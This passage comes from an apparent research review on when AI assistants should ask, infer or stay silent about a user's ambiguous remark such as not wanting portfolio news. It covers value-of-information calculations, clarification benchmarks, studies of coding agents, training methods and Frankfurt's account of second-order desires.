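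This uncertainty limits what we can conclude from small differences between models. Suppose a benchmark's labels match what users meant 86% of the time. A model that always identified what users meant would score 86%, and one that scored 90% would be matching some of the benchmark's mistakes. But doubtful labels can't explain the largest failures. People agreed with 86% of RPEval's "ignore" labels, while GPT-5 matched 12%.

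Labelling every case with one of a fixed set of roles also hides the uncertainty that matters most with passing remarks. The form due on Friday would need a label, even though the user may never have thought about forms. None of these sets includes "unclear", so a model gets no credit for recognising that the user's words don't show which role applies, or for asking.

Data about real behaviour can supply some of what fictional users can't. Jiang and colleagues used more than a million anonymised social media interactions to test whether a model could predict which post a user would engage with next. But each user in the data combines the histories of about ten similar people, so nobody could confirm what that "user" wanted. Engagement is also a poor guide to what someone wants when they are trying to resist temptation. The same benchmark checks whether a system still follows an instruction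 such as "show me less of this" after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days. This assumes that the instruction lasts at least a week, but a passing remark often leaves unclear how long the preference will last.

Researchers could get better labels by collecting real remarks, waiting for a relevant case to arise, and then asking each speaker whether they wanted the preference applied. This would be slow, and the wording of the question could affect the answer. For remarks like "I don't want to know", researchers would also have to ask without revealing what the person didn't want to know.

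## When is asking better than inferring?

An assistant should ask what the user meant by a remark when the answer could change what the assistant does and the likely improvement is worth the trouble of answering. Timing also matters with the portfolio remark, because asking about news can reveal that there is some.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The standard rule for choosing between asking and inferring appears in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a newly opened email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted it, or do nothing.

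Horvitz compares these options by expected utility: the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. If *p* is the chance that the user wants the calendar, then:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formula for doing nothing has the same form. Setting the two equal gives the probability above which acting is better:

p* = h / (h + b)

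Here *h* is the harm of opening the calendar for someone who doesn't want it, and *b* is the benefit of opening it for someone who does. The earlier rule for how sure an assistant should be before withholding a fraud alert uses the same formula, but the action is staying silent.

Asking usually annoys an uninterested user less than opening an unwanted calendar would, but helps an interested user less than opening it at once. This typically produces two thresholds for *p*. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help.

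### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to an assistant's questions:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

To estimate the first term, the assistant considers each answer the user might give, finds the best action for each, and weights each result by how likely that answer is. It asks only if the value of asking is greater than the burden on the user.

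Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to ask. In the earlier calculation from the user's words, the assistant was only 73% sure that the user minded just the daily rises and falls. But after an ordinary bad day on the market, the assistant should stay silent whichever meaning the user intended, so asking would not help.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant doesn't know what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more.

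Some assistants ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of how bad a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested this on a mixture of guessing games, where naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right illness earned 10. An assistant that is 90% sure expects to lose a tenth of a point on the animal and a whole point on the illness, so a question that isn't worth asking in one game can be worth asking in the other. Across all their tasks and penalties for asking, weighing the value of each question matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old now. The method also needs someone to say how bad each mistake would be, which the points did in the games, but a user's portfolio comes with no such points.

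People's habits are only a rough guide to when an assistant should ask. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), people rated how likely they would be to ask a question before carrying out a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Their ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was more than one way to carry out the request, such as two cabinets, but a third option did not raise them further. The seriousness of a possible mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, had a smaller effect. An assistant that copied these habits might ask about the cabinet almost as readily as about the door.

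Asking a question has drawbacks besides the time it takes to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research from 2004 showing that how well people do a task depends on when someone interrupts them. People also check an assistant's work less after answering its questions, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026).

### The form due on Friday

Suppose the broker's form has arrived, and the assistant can mention it, keep quiet or ask. If the user minded only the daily rises and falls, keeping quiet means they miss the deadline, at a cost of 20. If they had the broad meaning, mentioning the form costs 5. (This stretches the broad meaning from any news of how the investments are doing to any reminder of them.) The right choice costs nothing, and a question costs the user 1. With the unrounded probabilities, 8 in 11 for the narrow meaning and 3 in 11 for the broad one, the expected losses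 are:

- keeping quiet: 8/11 × 20 ≈ 14.5
- telling: 3/11 × 5 ≈ 1.36
- asking: 1

Keeping quiet is by far the worst option. If the user always answers correctly, asking is slightly better than telling, with a loss of 1 compared to an expected loss of 1.36.

But if the assistant asks on Wednesday, "Do you want to hear about things you have to do for your investments?", the user can guess that there is something to do. If that realisation adds a loss of 2 for a user who meant the remark broadly, the expected loss from asking rises to 1 + 3/11 × 2 ≈ 1.55. The assistant should then mention the form instead of asking.

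The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of the narrow meaning | Keep quiet | Tell | Ask, if the question reveals nothing | Ask, if it reveals there is news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1 | 2.92 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.73 | 14.5 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |

When the question reveals nothing, asking is best if the assistant's estimate is between 5% and 80%, Horvitz's two thresholds for this case. When the question reveals that there is news, the range shrinks to between 14% and 67%, which excludes the assistant's estimate of 73%. The answer is worth most at 20%, where telling and keeping quiet are equally bad, even though the assistant is least sure what the user meant at 50%.

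All these penalties are illustrative, and some affect the result much more than others. As long as the user answers correctly, the penalty for the missed deadline hardly matters, because telling beats keeping quiet whenever it is above about 2. The choice between telling and asking depends on how likely the broad meaning is, how much a user who meant it would mind the reminder, and the question's own penalty and what it reveals. If the reminder's penalty were 3 instead of 5, telling would beat even a question that revealed nothing. If it were 6, asking would be slightly better than telling, even though the question revealed that there was news. No assistant can measure a user's annoyance that precisely, so for the form it can reasonably tell or ask, but it shouldn't keep quiet.

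### Questions that give the news away

Medical ethicists have long argued about a similar problem in genetics. Laurie points out in *Duty and not Discretion?* that asking "Do you want to know if you suffer from condition X?" alerts the person that there is something to know. Laurie would presume against telling people unless there is very strong evidence that it could help them, for example because a treatment exists. By that standard, an assistant would mention the form and the fraud alert without asking first, and would neither mention nor ask about a market loss the user could do nothing about.

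An assistant that asks on the day of the remark avoids this problem, because nothing has happened yet. It might say, "Should I still tell you about anything you have to sign or deal with?" The question costs 1 once, and a correct answer saves 1.36 each time a form arrives. It pays if:

expected number of forms × 1.36 > 1

That is about three forms for every four such remarks. Asking is worthwhile if the user wants the preference to last a year and the broker sends even one form in that time, but probably not if the user only wants to get through a bad week. The case for asking is stronger because the same answer would also cover other events, such as a fraud alert.

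Geneticists have moved towards asking in advance. Sequencing a patient's whole genome to investigate one illness can reveal a high risk of another. Berkman's *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?* reports that in 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories look for a short list of serious, treatable conditions, and that doctors tell patients what was found without asking whether they wanted to know. After heavy criticism, the College decided that patients should be able to opt out before the sample goes to the laboratory, when nobody knows the result.

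Berkman thinks the College's original position was right. In a survey of nearly 5,000 people, 98% wanted to know about genetic risks of life-threatening conditions that doctors can prevent. Patients often misunderstand consent forms, and their views may change when they marry or have children, so asking everyone in advance will lead some people to unintentionally turn down information that could save their lives. Professionals in the focus groups for *DNA sequencing in oncology* had similar doubts, and added that nobody can foresee what later research will discover. The user with the portfolio has much the same problem in March, when they don't know what the broker will send in October.

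Mistaken answers matter a great deal in the case of the form. Suppose one user in ten gives the wrong answer, whichever meaning they had. Then 23% of users who say "leave the forms out" would want to hear about them. Keeping quiet has an expected loss of 0.23 × 20 ≈ 4.6, compared with 0.77 × 5 ≈ 3.9 for telling them. Telling is better even after the user has said no, so the question has no value because the answer can't change the best action. Asking has some value only if fewer than about 9% of answers are wrong. For the benefit on a single form to outweigh the burden of asking, the error rate has to be about 2% or less.

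A user would rightly object if an assistant asked for an instruction and then ignored it. But if the assistant obeys every answer and one in ten is wrong, the expected loss is 1.59 before counting the burden of the question, compared with 1.36 for telling without asking.

The assistant can reduce such mistakes by asking about a consequence, such as "Should I leave out a form even if you'd miss a deadline?" Berkman cites research in which many people changed their minds about the right not to know once they had to weigh the trade-offs in realistic cases. The wording may push some users towards a yes or a no, but they will know what they are agreeing to.

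Another option is to ask twice. In *Perspectives of researchers, science policy makers and research ethics committee members*, a survey about genetic research in Africa, 77% of respondents wanted researchers to ask participants when they joined a study and again when a finding appeared. The second request has the problem Laurie describes. *Germline mutations in BRCA1 and BRCA2 incidentally revealed* describes a team that hadn't asked beforehand and found ten mutations that raise the risk of cancer. The team contacted the carriers, or relatives of those who had died, and eight of the ten accepted the information. This doesn't show that eight in ten would have wanted to be contacted, because they already knew there was something to hear when they answered.

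An assistant can avoid this problem by asking again on a fixed date, such as the first day of each quarter, whatever has happened to the portfolio, so that the timing reveals nothing. Asking again is useful because a refusal may not reflect what the person wants years later, especially if a serious risk has turned up, as *An implementation framework for the feedback of individual research results* warns. The Friday form can't always wait for the next quarter, so the assistant still needs a rule for the time in between.

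### REVOIR

An assistant rarely has two tidy meanings with a probability for each. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR that makes the same kind of comparison with possibilities a language model writes for itself. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become weights, which serve as its belief about the user's intent.
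2. It drafts several questions and simulates how a user with each intent would answer them.
3. For each simulated answer, it revises the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. Averaging these estimates and subtracting the cost of the exchange gives the value of asking, V_ask.
4. It estimates the value of acting now, V_act, and asks only if V_ask is greater than V_act.

After a real answer, the model revises its belief and repeats the comparison.

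V_act also includes what the assistant could learn from a correction. If the user can easily correct a wrong guess, acting on a guess can teach the assistant as much as asking, and sometimes the guess is right. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several versions. In one setting, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.4 and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. With the same change, a simpler method that kept asking until the model was sure enough went from 3.9 questions to 9.9.

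Some wrong guesses about what the portfolio remark covers are easy to correct, but others aren't. If the assistant mentions the form to a user who didn't want to hear about it, the user can say so in a few words, and the assistant will know for next time. Correcting the assistant doesn't help a user who didn't want to hear about a large loss, because they have already heard about it. Users also can't correct an omission they don't know about.

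The second test, ADAPT, is a simulated kitchen where an assistant makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". The ranges below cover two groups of simulated users. For REVOIR, one group's preferences were among the examples in its prompt and the other group's were not.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
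| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 43–44% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 56–59% | About 2 |
| Knows the preferences already | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR did better than the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions, but its rule for when to ask doesn't explain all of the improvement. The best version tracked each possible preference separately. A version that tracked whole sets of preferences, and had no examples from other users, satisfied only 33% to 36% of them, about the same as simple prompting. An assistant might likewise do better by guessing the topic, duration and strength of the portfolio remark separately than by considering a few complete interpretations of it.

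The users in both tests were language models. In the kitchen, each simulated user had a list of preferences to answer from and an instruction to stay consistent. But the person who made the portfolio remark may have no settled preference about forms, and might answer differently next week. In the test with factual questions, people agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 judgments about whether an answer would have satisfied them, but in only 8 of 18 cases when the simulated user had rejected an answer. The method still worked fairly well when some of the simulated users' replies were unhelpful, such as "Just go with your best guess."

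Some evidence from real people supports asking about the missing details that matter most to the result. Pranav M R and colleagues used simulated users to train a small model to do this, then had 76 people use image-generating assistants in 456 sessions to reproduce reference pictures. With the trained assistant, people matched the pictures better, answered fewer questions and finished sooner. But they could consult a picture to answer each question, and someone who has said "I don't want to know" has no such reference.

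Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that if an assistant chooses the best action after each answer, asking a question never makes the expected result worse, before counting the question's cost. The proof applies only to questions that change only what the assistant knows. "Would you want to hear about a really large loss?" also changes what the user knows, so it can do harm even if the user answers perfectly. REVOIR's costs wouldn't include that harm either. In the factual test, a message had no cost until it exceeded a set number of words, so this ten-word question would have had none. To use REVOIR for such remarks, a developer would have to add a cost for giving the news away.

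### Alternatives to a question

Instead of asking, the assistant can state on the day of the remark that it will still mention anything the user has to sign. Suppose that reading this costs 0.3, and that only half of the users who mind hearing about forms object. The expected loss from each later form then falls from 1.36 to 0.68. The totals depend on how many forms arrive:

| Forms expected | Say nothing now, mention each form | State the assumption | Ask |
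|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.09 | 2.35 | 1 |

On these figures, the statement is best when about one form or slightly fewer is expected, and the question is best when several are. The last column assumes that users answer correctly. If they often answer carelessly, the statement is a better choice than the figures suggest, because its default is to mention the form and users have to make an effort to change that.

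The assistant can also take a first step that is easy to undo. Horvitz recommends limiting the harm from poor guesses and "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. For the form, an assistant could fill in the details it has and add "Sign document, due Friday" to the user's task list, without naming the broker. A user who didn't want the reminder would lose very little.

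An assistant's silence is easier to undo if the user can find what it left out. A page listing the withheld items would let the user look when they felt ready. The page shouldn't display a running count or a red badge, because either would reveal that something had happened.

Sometimes the assistant can find the missing information without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that share one person's attention, and notes that searching for an answer leaves that person free to help with other tasks. An assistant could check whether the broker would accept the form a week late, or whether the user has already signed it on the broker's website, in which case it wouldn't need to ask.

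Another way to avoid a question is to cover every likely meaning. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, a customer asked a bartender what drinks there were, without saying which kind they wanted. Participants tended to choose the answer that listed every drink when the bar had only four, but were more likely to ask what the customer was looking for when it had eight. Similarly, an assistant told to "keep it short" can give a brief answer first and put the details underneath. This doesn't work for "I don't want to know", because covering every meaning would mean telling the user the news.

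If the assistant neither asks nor states an assumption, it needs a default. For this remark, a sensible default is to leave out gains and losses of any size and treat every other topic as outside the remark until the user says otherwise. The user's words support this narrow reading most clearly, and the mistakes it causes are mostly mild, such as an unwanted mention of a form, though it doesn't settle the house question.

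### When the user doesn't want to be asked

A user who says "don't ask me about that" or "stop checking with me" makes questions less welcome without making the assistant any surer of what they want. They will get fewer interruptions and more wrong guesses, which may be the tradeoff they prefer. LookOut let users set this tradeoff directly by choosing how likely it had to be that they wanted help before the program asked or acted.

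Some questions are worth asking even when they burden the user more. If a question counted as a loss of 4 for this user instead of 1, asking about the form would never be better than both telling and keeping quiet, whatever the probabilities. But suppose the assistant is about to send the user's house deposit to an account number that differs from the one in the contract. Few people who say "stop checking with me" while choosing a train seat have that kind of payment in mind. If sending it to the wrong place would be a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, even a 2% chance of a mistake has an expected loss of 20, which is more than the 4 lost by asking.

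When a user says "don't ask me", the scope can be as unclear as with "don't tell me", but asking about it means doing what the user just objected to. The assistant can instead state an assumption, such as "I'll pick the seats myself and only check before spending more than $200." The user doesn't have to reply, and if they disagree, they have a specific limit to change.

A user who refuses questions hasn't given the assistant permission to act on any guess. Horvitz's option of doing nothing is often the right one when a mistake would be permanent. The assistant can leave the deposit unsent and write, "The account number doesn't match the contract, so I haven't sent this." The user can deal with it when they choose, provided the message reaches them before the payment is due.

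A user might say both "I don't want to know" and "don't ask me about it". An assistant can reply, "All right, I'll only mention things you have to deal with," and leave the subject there. If the user objects even to that, the assistant should consider it more likely that they meant "keep all of this away from me".

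## Do assistants ask when they should, and do people want them to?

People usually want an assistant to act on a preference they have stated clearly, and to ask or leave their options open when the preference is uncertain. Current models tend to act on the preference in both cases. People also seem willing to answer a few questions, but the studies showing this lasted about an hour or less, and their participants hadn't said "don't ask me about that".

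### What people choose

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 conversations, which spanned five languages. The judges chose the reply they preferred from several that handled the user's preference differently.

The study sorts preferences into three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it explicitly and not contradicted it, uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. In one example, a woman who always books three-star hotels says of a reunion weekend, "we might push the boat out a bit", which makes her preference uncertain.

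| What the reply does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledges a change and drops the old preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When the preference was uncertain, people chose one of the two kinds of question 55.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% when it was established. But they were choosing on behalf of fictional users and didn't have to answer the questions themselves, so choosing a question made no extra work for them.

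The study doesn't directly test how far a remark extends to a new topic. By its definition, the portfolio remark would still count as established when the fraud alert arrives, because the user said it explicitly and never took it back. A question about it would then probably count as "over-probing", the benchmark's term for asking about something the user has already settled. But the user may have settled only that they don't want to hear about gains and losses. The 90.4% therefore doesn't show that people want an assistant to apply an old remark to a case they never mentioned.

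### What models do

Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote their own replies to similar conversations. A panel of other models identified each reply's main strategy, and a reply counted as acceptable if people had favoured that strategy for that state of preference. Replies were acceptable 83.1% of the time for established preferences, 47.9% for revised ones and 36.9% for uncertain ones. GPT-5.4 did best on uncertain preferences, at 62%.

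The models did much better when they only had to pick a suitable reply. Given four replies to an uncertain preference, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82.4% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. If a model knows the answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, then:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.824

This makes *k* about 65%, still far above 36.9%. For established preferences, the same correction gives 81%, close to the 83.1% the models achieved when writing. So the gap appears mainly where models shouldn't act on the preference, which fits the bias towards applying preferences that Jang and colleagues found.

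When told which strategy to use, the models also carried it out correctly for 93% of uncertain preferences, so their difficulty was in choosing the right one.

Many replies combined strategies, such as recommending a three-star hotel and then asking whether the user wanted something grander. If a reply needs only one acceptable element to count, the figure for uncertain preferences rises to just under half. This scoring is lenient for hotel advice, where the user can ignore the recommendation, but it would be a poor way to score replies to the portfolio remark, because a reply that reports a four percent loss and then asks whether the user wants to know has already told them.

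### Prompts and training

Dey and colleagues tried five ways of improving the replies without retraining the models, and none worked well. Explaining the strategies raised the share of acceptable replies to uncertain preferences by 3.0 percentage points. Giving worked examples raised it by 3.5 points but lowered the share for established preferences by 3.4 points, because the models became more cautious in general.

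Telling the models which preferences were uncertain helped by only 0.4 points. Labeling notes in a memory system may therefore not help much, since an assistant could read "uncertain" beside the portfolio remark and still apply it to the form. Step-by-step reasoning added 2.7 points, but more reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort.

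Training did more. With a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for good replies, the average share of acceptable replies across four open-weight models rose from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for the strategy the model seemed to be choosing internally raised it to 65.5%. A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Jang and colleagues used, estimated that strategy from the model's activity as it began its reply. The extra reward was:

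r = −Σ P(a) × log[P(a) / Q(a)]

*P(a)* is the probability the probe assigns to strategy *a*, and *Q(a)* is the share of people who chose that strategy for a preference in the same state. For an uncertain preference, a model certain to act gets a reward of log 0.085, or about −2.5, while one certain to check first gets log 0.284, or about −1.3. The reward reaches its maximum of zero only when *P(a)* equals *Q(a)* for every strategy.

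The method therefore also penalises a model for always checking, although checking was the most popular choice. This avoids forcing one habit on everyone, but it doesn't teach the model which users want a question and which want options. A simulated user accepted 48.0% of the replies after this training, up from 43.5% with the standard reward, which means many replies with a suitable strategy still had other faults.

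### When questions make answers worse

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 models could discover a stranger's preferences by asking. They gave the models problems from ten existing tests, ranging from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as less jargon or more reassurance, and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

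Each model answered in three conditions: knowing nothing about the user, after a chance to ask questions over up to five turns, and with the full list of wishes. The researchers rated how well each answer suited the user and then calculated:

score = 100 × (after asking − knowing nothing) / (given the wishes − knowing nothing)

Suppose the generic answer is rated 3 out of 5 and the fully informed answer is rated 4. A model that asks and then gives an answer rated 3.5 scores 50, and one whose answer is rated 2.8 scores −20. Scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%). OpenAI's o3 scored −50 on a logic test. The formula exaggerates small differences when knowing the user's wishes hardly helps, but an improvement over the generic answer can get a negative score only if the fully informed answer is worse than the generic one.

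Five of the 21 models improved on all ten tests, so asking didn't always hurt. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and their answers tended to suit users better when they asked more. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, extra questions helped on social problems and hurt on mathematics and science.

Trying to suit the user also made models less accurate. Accuracy averaged 65.2% with no information about the user, 61.8% with a full list of the user's preferences, and 60.1% after asking. About two thirds of the drop occurred even when models had the full list and didn't need to ask. The models tested are old, so the size of the drop may differ in newer ones.

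These results are consistent with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof that asking a question can't make the expected result worse, leaving aside the burden of asking. The proof assumes that the assistant makes the best use of the answer, and these models often didn't. An assistant could ask a sensible question about the portfolio remark, be told "yes, still tell me about forms", and then bring up forms in every conversation about money.

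### Learning which questions to ask

The image-generation study by Pranav M R and colleagues shows how much the choice of question matters. To train their model, they took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered:

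reward = missing details recovered / details removed

With a patient user and one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. The training therefore improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

Training the model to ask good questions didn't teach it when to stop. When two trained versions could decide how many questions to ask, they asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the number was fixed. Developers may have to train an assistant separately to ask enough questions.

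In the study with 76 people, the assistant kept asking questions until the participant stopped it or it reached a limit of 15. People answered 2.8 questions per picture on average with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, a round took 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9, and the final description moved about twice as far towards the reference. But each exchange was longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. Someone who says "stop asking me things" could find three long questions more annoying than five short ones, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure the burden.

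### How many questions will people put up with?

The median participant in that study answered three questions per picture, far below the limit. Participants could earn a bonus for a good match, which gave them a reason to continue, but those who stopped after three questions weren't necessarily irritated.

To simulate impatience, the researchers had assumed that a user becomes more likely to stop as the questions continue. If the limit is *B* questions, the chance that the user answers no more than *b* of them is:

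(b / B)^1.5

With a limit of ten, 35% of simulated users would stop within five questions. This formula doesn't account for how useful the questions are, whereas real people stopped sooner when the questions were better. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they've said enough. If so, an assistant shouldn't learn a fixed limit such as "never more than three", because a user's patience depends partly on what the questions have already achieved.

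*Is That Clear?* tested whether people liked being asked questions. Half of the 180 participants received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. Those who answered questions were slightly more satisfied (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt better understood. Only 17% of them agreed that answering took extra effort. They also asked for fewer changes based on personal taste, so the questions saved some work later.

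These questions were unusually good. GPT-5 wrote three candidates for each decision, the researchers kept the one they rated highest, and every answer visibly affected the recommendation. People may not welcome questions as much from an assistant that asks whatever comes to mind.

The questions also made people less careful. When a recommendation broke a requirement they had been given, people accepted it unchanged 52% of the time after answering questions, compared with 39% without them. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then follow the answer but pick a lock that would arrive after the deadline. A user who has told the assistant to keep mentioning forms might similarly stop checking for deadlines.

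Both studies paid people to finish, so they can't show how many would abandon an assistant that kept asking questions. In the decisions they used, the questions also revealed nothing people would rather not know. Someone who doesn't want to think about their portfolio may dislike even a short, well-chosen question about it.

Assistants that don't ask can be irritating too. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that chatbots seldom asked for clarification in real conversations, and that users often had to correct them or rephrase a request. In a comparison dataset of people talking to human assistants, only 4% of the users' relevant conversational moves were rephrased requests and 3% were corrections. The two sets of conversations involved different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how many corrections a question would have prevented.

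### Coding agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from much longer use. It analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs software for a user. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures from Anthropic's chart reproduced by the software company Cosmic.

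The agent sometimes stopped for reasons other than working out what the user meant. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%, and asking for a password or other access for 12%. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

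In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". They collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 16.4% figure comes from tasks that are more complex than most, and even there the agent asks nothing in about five turns out of six. The developers in the second study may also work differently from Claude Code's other users. Neither study measured how often the agent should have asked. An agent can ask twice as often as users interrupt and still miss most of the times when it should ask, and many of the objections in SWE-chat probably had nothing to do with a missing question.

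*CONTRA* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, coding agents left to decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions. It also reports that a method that triggers a question whenever several draft programs behave differently produces many unnecessary ones, since the user may not care about the difference.

The timing of questions made a large difference in *SWE-Clar* (2026), where agents built software from incomplete instructions. With one of the two models tested, 30 projects succeeded only when the agent finished its questions before coding, and 7 succeeded only when it could keep asking as it worked. With the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. *SWE-Clar* suggests that agents should check the critical requirements before coding and update their plans when a later answer changes an assumption. An assistant that asks about forms in March may similarly do better than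 one that asks in October, when months of messages and notes may already reflect a wrong guess.

### Does training discourage questions?

Developers often train models on people's ratings of individual replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this discourages models from asking questions, because a question looks incomplete next to an answer and its benefit comes only later.

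Suppose 60% of people who ask about "football" mean soccer and 40% mean the American game. Each rater prefers a correct answer to a question, and a question to an answer about the wrong sport. If raters judge only the first reply, an answer about soccer beats "Which kind?" by 60 votes to 40. The result can reverse if raters answer the question and judge the model's next reply. If that reply is right 90% of the time, asking satisfies 90% of raters, while answering at once still satisfies 60%.

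Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to look ahead in the conversation, using simulated users with different meanings in mind. When asking and answering directly scored the same, the direct answer was preferred, to discourage needless questions. The models' answers matched what the users wanted 4% to 5% better than after training on ratings of single replies, and a version that could choose whether to ask was about 3% more accurate in deciding when to do so. This shows that looking ahead helps, but not that ratings of single replies caused the habits of commercial models, whose training was much more complicated.

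*STaR-GATE* (2024) cites research showing that training on preferences can make a model less able to ask follow-up questions. Other experiments confirm that a model's behavior depends on what it is rewarded for. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and ask for the missing information. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them.

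A reward can also depend on how good a question is. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking an irrelevant question, and adds up to 1 point for asking about missing information. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out what a speaker was referring to. One trained model asked a question in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones. Another method asked questions but was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a model that never asked.

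The study by Dey and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that rating replies one at a time necessarily discourages questions. People in the study compared single replies and still preferred a question to immediate action when the user's preference was uncertain. The study's reinforcement learning also scored single replies, and it made the models choose better strategies.

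The difference may depend on whether the rater can see the ambiguity. People in that study had just read a conversation in which the user's preference became doubtful. A rater who types "football" with soccer in mind sees nothing to clarify, so an assistant that asks about it seems slow-witted. Developers could reduce this problem by showing raters several things the user might have meant before asking them to compare replies.

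That would help less with the portfolio remark, because a question asked in March may not be useful until a form arrives in October. Even a rater who followed the budget conversation to its end would see only the interruption. To reward such a question, developers would need to rate it after the later event or simulate that event during training.

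## When should a remark yield to a later request or to the person's interests?

An assistant can understand exactly what the user meant by the portfolio remark and still have a reason to set it aside. The user might ask whether they can afford a house when an honest answer would reveal a loss. They might start opening the broker's app every evening, which suggests they now want to know. Or a thief might get into the account, and the user would lose a lot of money if the assistant said nothing.

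How firmly the assistant should hold to the remark in these cases depends partly on whether wishes about one's own wishes deserve special weight.

### The authority of second-order desires

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguishes ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some other desire. He gives most importance to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. One of his examples is an unwilling addict, who hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. Another addict has no view about which desire he should act on. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, Frankfurt thinks the force moving him is, in a sense, not his own.

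An argument for holding to the portfolio remark could build on this:

1. People have desires about which of their desires should move them.
2. In forming such a desire, a person takes a side in their own inner conflict.
3. The side they take represents them better than the desire they reject.
4. Anyone acting on their behalf should therefore support that side.
5. The portfolio remark takes a side against the user's urge to look.
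6. The assistant should therefore stay silent even when the user gives in to the urge.

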